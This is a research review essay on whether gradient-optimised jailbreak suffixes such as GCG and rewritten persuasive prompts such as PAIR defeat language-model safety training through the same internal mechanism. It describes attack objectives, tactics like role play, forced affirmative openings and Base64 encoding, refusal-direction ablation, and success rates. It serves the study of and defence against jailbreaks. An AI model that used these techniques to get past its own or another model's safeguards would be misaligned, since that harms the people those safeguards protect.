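# Do Different Jailbreak Prompts Work the Same Way? Optimised Suffixes, Rewritten Requests and the Compliance Hypothesis

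## Jailbreak prompts and how researchers look inside a model

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks add a gibberish string of characters and word fragments, found by computer search, to the end of the request. Others are ordinary prose, in which a person or another model has reworded the request until the target model answered it. Although the two kinds look very different, the compliance hypothesis is that both work the same way, by surrounding the request with a context that brings the model to comply. Testing this requires comparing what the two kinds of prompt do inside the model, and the tools for that have limits.

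### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model will continue almost any request, including harmful ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on 330 harmful instructions, and a judge rated 68.6% of its answers harmful. The chat version, which Meta had safety-trained, gave no harmful answers.

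Safety training mostly combines two methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example conversations and adjusts its weights so that the example answers become more probable. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that including about 5% of such examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

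*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model, describes both steps in detail. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe behaviour, some using false premises, role play or appeals to authority, and then wrote the answers the model should give. After a few thousand such examples, the developers switched entirely to RLHF. They also used context distillation, in which the model answers hostile prompts with an added preface describing it as a safe and responsible assistant, and then learns to give the same answers without the preface. When asked for an email to scam someone out of $10,000, the model wrote it before safety RLHF, but afterwards refused and gave some advice about honest communication.

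Much of the safety a model learns this way can depend on the first few words of its answers. Qi and colleagues found that 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety-trained models given the first few tokens of a harmful answer completed it more than half the time. Qi and colleagues suggest this happens because people rarely write training examples that start to comply and then refuse, and because a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

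Developers have since changed their training methods. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes preference data in which some of the bad answers come from jailbreak templates and needless refusals also count as bad answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that teaching a model when to refuse makes it brittle when users hide their intent. For GPT-5, they multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, to set the reward for each answer, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. Most research on how jailbreaks work concerns older models trained to refuse.

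### Two ways to build a jailbreak

A gradient-based attack uses the model's own gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output, to choose tokens that make a compliant answer more likely. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the user's request exactly as it stands and appends an optimised suffix. The search aims at an affirmative opening, meaning first words that agree to the request and restate it. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole input, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the desired opening of $H$ tokens. The loss is

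$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with exactly those words. If that probability is one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9; if it is one half, the loss is 0.7. GCG drives the number down by swapping tokens in the suffix one at a time, with the gradients as a guide to which swaps are worth trying. Nothing in the loss rewards readable text, so the suffixes usually come out unreadable.

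The loss that Zou and colleagues minimised to find a suffix contains no harmful material beyond the restated request. They relied on the model carrying on as it had begun, which fits what Qi and colleagues later found about the first words of a response. They had the target opening repeat the request because a suffix that merely makes the model say yes might do so by changing the subject. Minimising the total loss over many requests and several models gives a suffix that works broadly. Suffixes built on open models also worked on commercial systems whose weights the researchers never saw, though very unevenly. When an attack counted as successful if any one of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

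Rewriting attacks change the wording of the request itself. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, in which one language model attacks another. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores whether the answer fulfils the harmful objective. If it does not, the attacker sees its own prompt, the target's reply and the score, and tries again. The attacker is instructed to use logical appeal, endorsement from an authority, or role play, so PAIR's prompts resemble attempts at persuasion. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights. Against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with about ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, PAIR succeeded on only 4% and GCG on 2%.

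GCG and PAIR differ in their objectives as well as their texts. GCG optimises for a handful of opening words, regardless of the rest of the answer, whereas PAIR's judge scores the whole answer and gives no credit for any particular opening. The target of a PAIR attack also never receives the original request. This complicates comparison, because the reworded request may be slightly different and milder, and some of the change inside the model may reflect that.

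### Scoring a jailbreak

Researchers summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. Somebody or something has to decide which answers count, and the field calls this the judge. For $n$ requests $q_i$, with up to $K$ answers $y_{it}$ to each and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right].$$

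Published success rates for the same attack on the same model vary widely. For GCG tuned to one request at a time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% and Chao and colleagues 2%. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists 34.5%. The three papers used different sets of requests and different judges.

Early studies often counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This method is easy but misleading, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on 50 requests and scored the answers in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching, but 2.7% of the time when a language model applied StrongREJECT, a rubric that asks how specific and convincing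 the answer is. Many of the answers that phrase matching counted as successes only translated the request back into English. Their figures for GCG and PAIR also show how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate.

| Judge | Llama 2, GCG | Llama 2, PAIR | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, PAIR | Vicuna, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase found | 34% | 88% | 90% | 96% | 30% |
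| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% | 60% | 36% | 44% | 4% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT rubric | 18% | 8% | 34% | 34% | 24% |

On Llama 2, which attack looks stronger depends on the judge. With no jailbreak (last column), Vicuna complied with about a quarter of the requests according to the StrongREJECT rubric, but only 4% according to the fine-tuned classifier.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds about 60% of the time over 90 independent tries, and PAIR made up to 90 queries per request in Chao and colleagues' experiments. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately, and that many published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Some automated judges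 are more accurate than others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six of them against human labels. The best, which breaks a request into sub-questions, agreed with people 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on the other. A weaker judge had a precision of 64.7% on the harder dataset, so about a third of the responses it counted as jailbreaks were not. Such errors carry over into any study that sorts prompts into successes and failures before looking inside the model.

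### Activations and the tokens before the answer

Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Every layer adds to the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

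Chat software wraps each request in a template, with marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These tokens come between the request and the answer and are the same for every request, so researchers can compare their activations across prompts with different wording. The model's decision to answer or refuse also seems to form at these tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the tokens announcing the assistant's turn carry a much clearer signal of harmfulness than the latest token of the answer. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, blocked attention from GCG suffixes to the template tokens, and the jailbreaks consistently failed. Most studies of jailbreaks read the activation of the last template token.

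### Probes, directions and interventions

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones produce (3, 1) and (1, 3).

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations. A simple one computes $P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -5.3$, a request with activation (4, 7) has $w \cdot h + b = 2.7$, which gives a probability of 0.94. For a request with activation (3, 1), the values are −2.7 and 0.06.

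A difference-of-means direction needs no training. Researchers average the activations over a set $A$ of prompts with some property and a set $B$ without it, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

The harmful examples average (5, 6) and the harmless ones average (2, 2), so the difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Researchers compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96.

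What the direction represents depends on which sets of prompts researchers compare. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the activations for 128 harmless requests from those for 128 harmful ones. They did this at many layers and template positions, then picked the direction that best controlled refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the activations for prompts that the model answered from those for prompts that it refused. The two methods give nearly the same direction if the model refuses every harmful request and no others. They differ when jailbreaks are included, because a jailbroken request is harmful but the model answers it.

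Steering and ablation both change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha r$. With $\alpha = 1$, the harmless request at (1, 3) moves to (4, 7), exactly where one of the harmful requests sits. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r.$$

If $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8), the part of (4, 7) along $\hat r$ has length 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues found that adding their direction at one layer made models refuse harmless requests, and that removing it at every layer and token made them answer harmful ones.

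A probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test of this by Elazar and colleagues, who erased a property from a model's representations and measured the change in behaviour. How well a probe could detect the property did not predict how much the model's behaviour changed when it was erased.

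A probe may also detect something other than what its designer intended. One check is to train it on scrambled labels, since a probe that still does well must be memorising. Another is to test it on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a harmfulness probe on Google's Gemma-3-4b model scored 99.6% on the kind of data it was trained on, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests. The probe had probably learned surface features of one dataset. The same could be true of any probe used as the only evidence that a jailbroken model still "knows" a request is harmful.

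Interventions come closer to showing that the model uses a direction. If removing the direction changes the model's behaviour and removing a randomly chosen one does not, the model's computation depended on the original direction. Steering shows that adding a direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary prompts produce it that way, particularly when $\alpha$ is large and the activation lands where no real prompt would put it. Ablation can also produce unrealistic activations. In the example it sets the component along $\hat r$ to 0, while the harmless requests have 2.6 and 3.0, so the altered activation resembles neither group. The evidence is strongest when the jailbreak alone moves activations along a direction that interventions have separately shown to matter.

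Researchers need a model's weights to compute gradients and read activations, so most of this research uses open models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, such as Vicuna, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Ben-Tov and colleagues did their main analysis on a model with only 2 billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion. The leading commercial systems are far more capable, and their developers train them differently. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) begins to test how much these differences matter. The researchers trained three open models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changed how the model computes refusal. In all three models, training on written-out reasoning about safety produced a distinct kind of computation. A mechanism found in Llama-2-7B-Chat may therefore be absent from a model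 that learned to refuse in another way.

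## What it would mean for different jailbreaks to share a mechanism

The claim that an optimised suffix and a rewritten request "work the same way" can mean three things. The weakest version is that both lead the model to give a harmful answer. A stronger version is that both cause the same change inside the model on the way to that answer. The strongest is that this change also has the same cause, because the model responds to something in the suffix that it would also respond to in a persuasive paragraph. Both attacks would be forms of persuasion only if this strongest version were true.

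Some researchers use "mechanism" to mean the technique behind a prompt, whereas the compliance hypothesis concerns processes inside the model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, sorts single-message attacks into seventeen mechanisms in the first sense and assigns each attack to exactly one. Under this definition, two attacks that use different techniques have different mechanisms even if they affect the model's activations in the same way.

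### Same behaviour, same change, same reason

Any two successful jailbreaks end in the same behaviour by definition. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, showed how much information a single success label can leave out. They gave three open models 100 harmful requests, in plain form and in nine rewritten or reformatted versions. For each prompt, they forced the model to begin its answer with each of its 100 most likely first tokens and sampled 100 continuations from each. This let them estimate how likely an answer starting with a given token was to be harmful.

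They then took the attacked prompts whose most likely first token led to harm at least half the time, and checked where the same token led after the plain request. In some cases it also led to harm there. In others, it was among the plain request's 100 most likely first tokens but usually led to a safe answer. In the rest, it was not among those 100. This third pattern made up 75.6% of cases on Gemma 4, while on Qwen 3.8 the second was the most common, at 56.7%. Gemma 3 showed a mixture. Zhou and Wang present these as observable patterns, not causes, and none of their nine attacks was an optimised suffix. Still, attacks with the same success label had changed the models' answers in different ways.

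Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found something similar in models altered directly instead of through prompts. They made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests by fine-tuning on harmful answers, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, or by editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction. All three methods brought the models close to the top of a five-point harmfulness scale. When asked, the reinforcement-learning models still rated the requests as policy violations, but the fine-tuned models mostly did not. On Qwen, an instruction to reflect on safety before answering cut the harmfulness score of the reinforcement-learning version from 5.0 to 1.0, but that of the fine-tuned version only from 4.8 to 4.1. On Llama, the two versions scored about the same with the instruction (2.7 and 2.5), so it is not a reliable way to distinguish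 the two kinds of failure.

Several papers have suggested, sometimes only implicitly, that different jailbreaks cause the same internal change. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, list earlier work that suggested this and call the claim the Universality Hypothesis, which they reject. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) make the strongest version of the claim in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, where they argue that attacks including GCG and PAIR share a universal mechanism, the suppression of the refusal direction. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed a jailbreak vector for each type of attack, which is the average change in activations that the attack causes. They found that subtracting one type's vector could stop attacks of other types, but they are more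 cautious than Yu and colleagues, writing in the version published in 2026 that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

There is much less evidence that the attacks work for the same reason. *Sockpuppetting* (2026), a paper on attacks that combine optimisation with a ready-made opening for the model's answer, discusses two explanations of why gradient-based suffixes succeed. The first is that the suffix makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, and the model then continues from that opening. The second is that suffixes sometimes encode tactics like those people use, such as role play, and that the agreeing opening is just a convenient proxy for willingness to comply. The paper could not rule out either explanation and suggests that each is right some of the time. Only the second would support calling a suffix persuasive.

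For readable prompts, persuasion has a fairly clear meaning. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) summarises work by Zeng and colleagues, who identified forty persuasion techniques, including logical argument, appeals to authority, praise, false urgency and threats. Each technique works through the meaning of its words. For a suffix to persuade in this sense, the model would have to find a similar meaning in its tokens. A suffix that moved the activations to where a good argument would have moved them, but by some other route, would not count as persuasion.

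### Four readings of "brought to comply"

Even for one attack, the claim that context "brings the model to comply" is ambiguous. The context could make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. It could leave the model's representation of the harm intact but weaken the refusal that normally follows. It could leave refusal at full strength but increase the tendency to comply until that outweighs it. Or the model might not have represented the request as harmful even without the context. In the table, the harmfulness signal is the strength of the activation along a direction that tracks whether a request is harmful, and the refusal signal is its strength along the refusal direction.

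| Reading | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | What should bring refusal back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the request harmless | Low because of the context | Low as a result | Removing the misleading context, or restoring the harmfulness signal |
| It judges the request harmful, but refusal weakens | As high as for the plain request | Low | Restoring the refusal signal; more harmfulness signal should do little |
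| The pull towards agreement grows | As high as for the plain request | As high as for the plain request | Removing whatever favours agreement |
| It never recognises the harm | Low throughout, with or without a supporting argument | Low | Putting the request in a form that safety training covered |

Each of the first three has some support. *JailbreakLens* (2024) concludes that jailbreaks vary in strategy but fundamentally work by deceiving the model about harm. On some prompts, though, it found that refusal words remained likely in the final layers while agreement words overtook them, which looks more like a growing pull towards agreement. By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an attack that cut refusals from 100% to 3% on a small model without weakening its internal representation of harm. Yu and colleagues treat the refusal direction as also measuring harmfulness,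 so their results cannot distinguish a model convinced that a request is harmless from one whose refusal has only weakened.

The clearest case of persuasion is a jailbreak that convinces the model a harmful request is harmless. Flattery or a threat might also persuade a model to answer a request that it still represents as harmful, by making it more inclined to agree. A model that never recognises the harm has not been persuaded. And if a rewriting attack has made the request milder, the model could correctly judge it less harmful.

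### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two mechanisms by which safety training fails, an early explanation of jailbreaks that researchers still use. They tested this explanation on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, labelling each answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these goals can conflict. One attack tells the model to start its answer with a cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions. Once the phrase is there, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in ordinary text. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers 3% of the time when asked plainly, 22% with this attack, and 6% when the required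 opening was a plain greeting. Another attack, which forbids words and phrases typical of refusals, succeeded 25% of the time, but never when Wei and colleagues reversed the rules to encourage apologies.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand inputs that it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 complied 34% of the time and Claude v1.3 38%. The attack needs a model that can understand the encoded request. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, could not handle the encoding, so 91% of its results were unclear.

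Competing objectives fit the idea of a single mechanism fairly well. A required opening, a role-play scenario and a suffix optimised for an affirmative opening could all shift the balance between objectives in the same way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also puts claims of an educational or research purpose in this category, which would include many of the appeals that PAIR uses. Mismatched generalisation fits much less well, since an encoded request need not contain any inducement to comply. It is also unclear which of the four readings describes it. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model responds to such inputs without safety considerations, as if the harm had gone unrecognised. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model recognises the harm but does not trigger refusal.

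The results for Claude v1.3 also suggest two separate weaknesses. Role play and requiring a cheerful opening failed every time, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. But encoding the request in Base64 worked 38% of the time, and hiding it among unrelated tasks worked 47% of the time. Wei and colleagues tested only 32 requests and had no access to the weights, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly.

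GCG could belong to either category. Its loss rewards an affirmative opening, which fits competing objectives, but its gibberish suffixes are unlike anything in normal safety training, which fits mismatched generalisation. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors transferred between the two categories. Different causes may therefore produce the same internal change, which would support the claim that jailbreaks share an internal change but not the claim that they work for the same reason.

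### The mixture account

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give what amounts to a formal version of compliance-inducing context. They treat a model as a weighted mixture of an ill-behaved and a well-behaved distribution over text. For jailbreaks, these can be thought of as a compliant component $P_C$ and a refusing component $P_R$:

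$$P = \pi P_C + (1-\pi) P_R.$$

The prior weight $\pi$ is the share of the compliant component before the model has read any prompt. Safety training may make it tiny, but Wolf and colleagues assume that it does not reach zero. By Bayes' rule, a context $x$ changes the weight to $\pi_x$, where

$$\frac{\pi_x}{1-\pi_x} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P_C(x)}{P_R(x)}.$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.001, so the odds on the compliant component are 1 to 999. An attacker adds a piece of context that is ten times as likely under the compliant component as under the refusing one. The odds become 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. A second such piece raises the probability to about 9%, a third to about 50%, and a fourth to about 91%. Most of the change therefore comes from the third and fourth pieces, after the first two seem to have little effect.

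Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\pi} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences can bring the whole model close to its ill-behaved component. Here $\beta$ is a lower bound on the average evidence each sentence provides, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining gap in behaviour. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\pi$, suppressing bad behaviour further gives limited protection. In the example, a prior of one in a million instead of one in a thousand would cost the attacker only three more pieces of context.

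They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Since nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used text sampled from it as the prompt. The fitted value of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\pi}$ was 3 sentences, close to the prompt length at which the original model's behaviour changed. The test measured agreeableness, a personality trait, rather than willingness to answer harmful requests.

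The formula depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish gibberish from argument. Suppose a suffix has probability $10^{-60}$ under the compliant component and $10^{-63}$ under the refusing one, while a fluent paragraph has $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-43}$. The paragraph is far more probable, but both ratios are 1,000 and both raise the compliant share from 0.1% to 50%. The mixture account therefore gives a precise sense in which any text can induce compliance, but it cannot establish that a suffix works by persuasion.

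It also doesn't explain why a particular string of gibberish would be a thousand times more likely under the compliant component. Readable text is easy to explain, because in ordinary writing a villain's speech tends to come before villainous behaviour. Without an independent way to identify the components, one could say after the fact that any successful prompt had a high ratio. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a partial way to identify one, using an internal feature that responds more strongly to jailbreaks that give the model a new persona than to other jailbreaks. The feature separated the two groups with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If this feature corresponds to a component in the mixture, many jailbreaks seem to rely on something else.

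In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers matching a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and steered its activations towards that persona. A formula in which both interventions add to the log-odds predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. Evidence from examples accumulated more slowly than simple multiplication implies. If three pieces of context counted as only $\sqrt{3}$ pieces, the probability in the example above would be about 5%, and reaching 50% would take nine pieces. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) adds that varied harmful examples give more independent evidence than repetitive ones.

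Bigelow and colleagues call the odds a "belief", but a change in belief in this technical sense is not evidence of persuasion. Steering also changes the odds, by adding a vector to the model's activations, and that does not give the model a reason for anything.

### The outcome confound

If a suffix and a rewritten request produce similar activations, the two prompts may act on the model in the same way. But the activations could also be similar only because both prompts succeeded, since a model that is about to comply may look different from one that is about to refuse, whatever led it there. This ambiguity is most serious at the last template token, where most studies read activations and where the decision to refuse seems to form.

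Two jailbreaks can appear to change a model's activations in similar ways just because both stop it from refusing. Suppose an activation has three numbers, where the first tracks whether the model is about to refuse and the other two track features of the text. If a suffix changes the activation by (−4, 3, 0) and a rewritten request changes it by (−4, 0, 3), the cosine between these changes is 16/25, or 0.64, which looks like substantial similarity. Without the first number, the cosine is 0, so all of the similarity comes from the shared outcome.

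For comparison, most of the jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues built had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 with one another. They built vectors only for types of attack that worked, reasonably, because a vector for a failed attack would be meaningless. But this means the vectors may be similar just because the attacks all succeeded. Their control, a random vector of the same size, shows that the effects of steering are not just noise, but it cannot show whether the vectors share a cause or only a result.

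Interventions alone do not solve the problem. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so making it refuse a jailbroken request this way is little evidence of why it had complied. A better comparison would include failed attempts with the same type of attack, as well as harmless requests that the model accepts. If jailbroken requests resemble each other more closely than they resemble accepted harmless ones, compliance alone cannot explain the resemblance.

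Kirch and colleagues tried to separate what triggers a jailbreak from its consequences by reading the prompt's activations instead of the answer's. They trained probes on nine types of attack to predict whether a prompt would succeed, then tested them on a tenth type. If every successful prompt left the same trace, the probes should have worked on the new type. Their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. These results count against a shared trace, but the probes may have learned to recognise the types of attack that usually succeed. The probes also read the prompt's final token, where the activations may already reflect the answer the model will give.

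## Whether optimised suffixes say the same things as rewritten prompts

If an optimised suffix works for the same reason as a persuasive paragraph, its text should show some sign of that. GCG's suffixes look like noise, but many contain recognisable words, and researchers have tested whether those words matter in two ways. One method makes the gradient search produce readable text, to see what it finds. The other uses a language model to rewrite unreadable suffixes as ordinary prose. Both produce prompts that resemble the ones people write, but some of that resemblance could come from the methods themselves.

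### A gradient search that rewards readable text

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, gave a GCG-style search a second objective. (Liu and colleagues used the same name for a different attack, a genetic algorithm that starts from jailbreak prompts written by people.) The first objective is the same as GCG's, to make an affirmative opening more likely. The second is to choose tokens that a language model would expect to come next. The search writes the suffix from left to right. If $c$ is the request plus the suffix so far and $t$ is the desired opening, the score of a candidate token $x$ is

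$$w \log p(t \mid c, x) + \log p(x \mid c),$$

where $w$ sets the balance between the two objectives. Where many words would read naturally, the first term mostly decides which one the search picks. Where grammar leaves only one or two options, the second term does.

Zhu and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. Prompts from real users had a median perplexity of 126. GCG's suffixes for Vicuna-7B averaged about 288,000, while those from the new search averaged 12, making them more predictable than most user prompts. On requests the search had not seen, the readable suffixes succeeded 88.0% of the time and GCG's 96.4%, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success.

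The search had no examples of jailbreaks to copy, yet its suffixes used tactics familiar from jailbreaks written by people. Zhu and colleagues sorted them by the two mechanisms that Wei and colleagues had proposed. Some suffixes moved the request into fiction, a foreign language or a programming exercise, where safety training may not generalise. Others gave detailed instructions about the form of the answer, which made following instructions conflict with safety. The paper gives examples of both groups but does not count the suffixes in each, so it is hard to know how typical the examples are. The five in the main text change the setting or the format of the answer, and none uses flattery, cites an authority or offers a reason to help.

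The readability objective may explain much of the resemblance. It limits the search to text that a language model would predict after a request, and people often follow a request with a setting, a format or a style. Almost any readable suffix would therefore somewhat resemble what a person might add. The affirmative-opening objective still has an effect, since tokens chosen for readability alone did little to jailbreak the model. The experiment shows that when the search is limited to fluent text, the suffixes that work include tactics people had already discovered, but it does not show that GCG's unreadable suffixes contain the same tactics in scrambled form.

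Zhu and colleagues took suffixes optimised only on Vicuna-7B and tested them on commercial models. The readable suffixes got past GPT-3.5's refusals 66.1% of the time and GPT-4's 29.4%, against 16.7% and 0% for GCG's. Models trained on similar text probably interpret an ordinary sentence in similar ways, but may react differently to a strange sequence of tokens. If so, readable suffixes work more through their meaning than GCG's do, even though both searches optimise for the same opening to the model's reply.

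The results on other models are less consistent. With a single training request, readable suffixes generalised better than GCG's on Vicuna (77.6% against 44.0%) but slightly worse on Pythia-12B (82.0% against 88.7%). Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack with readable suffixes. At the two settings that favoured readability most, only about one in ten unseen requests succeeded. A third setting raised this to 35.0%, but perplexity rose to 769, and results varied a lot between runs. Starting from human jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues' genetic algorithm finds readable prompts that work on Llama 2, but the gradient search had trouble finding them on its own.

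### Translating suffixes into prose

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, took unreadable suffixes that already worked and gave each one to a second language model, which interpreted the fragments and then rewrote the request and suffix together as a fluent prompt. They tested these prompts on seven commercial models from the GPT and Claude 3 families, using 200 harmful requests and at most ten attempts at each. The translated prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, as scored by a classifier, compared with 9.6% for the original requests and 42.6% for suffixes from an improved version of GCG.

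Li and colleagues conclude that the suffixes contain meaning that triggers the models' weaknesses, and that translating them makes this meaning clear to other models. The translations have much in common. Most specify the tone, style, structure or format of the answer, and some ask the model to write in the manner of a named person or to add an unrelated topic at the end. The interpretation of one suffix asked for a detached, unemotional tone, whereas emotional appeals are a standard persuasion technique.

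Two examples are direct evidence that models respond to the meaning of at least some words in a suffix. One suffix for Llama-2-13B-Chat mentioned a harmless topic among fragments of code, and the model's answers accepted the harmful request and said the harmless topic would come afterwards. Another suffix, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contained words about style, and the model's answer said it would be in that style. But those words may not be why the models complied with the harmful requests. Deleting them and checking whether the suffixes still worked would have been a better test.

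Li and colleagues printed ten suffixes with their translations, and seven contain the word that usually begins the target opening, or a longer string built on it. This is expected, since the search rewards that opening. Wei and colleagues had already found that telling a model how to begin its answer can jailbreak it. Some suffixes may be garbled versions of that instruction, which would be a less interesting kind of meaning than persuasion.

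The translator may also have added persuasive content. It was told that the suffix had made a model comply, asked to write a new prompt that would do the same, and invited to use its imagination. In one published case, it turned a meaningless string that looked like a brand name into a technology company, wrote the request in that company's name, and added reassurances about privacy that had no basis in the suffix. Some translations also made the request milder. One asked for the general strategies an attacker might use instead of the steps of a computer attack, and another recast a persuasive article as satire.

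The versions of the method that Li and colleagues tested help show where its success came from. The basic version, with one suffix per request, succeeded 61.8% of the time, and joining two suffixes raised this to 68.3%. Having the model rephrase the harmful request before translating it added another 13.5 points, although that step does not involve the suffix. For GPT-4, rephrasing raised the rate from 46.5% to 70.0%. The choice of translator also mattered. For suffixes optimised on Vicuna, translations by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked on GPT-4o mini 46.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for Vicuna's own translations.

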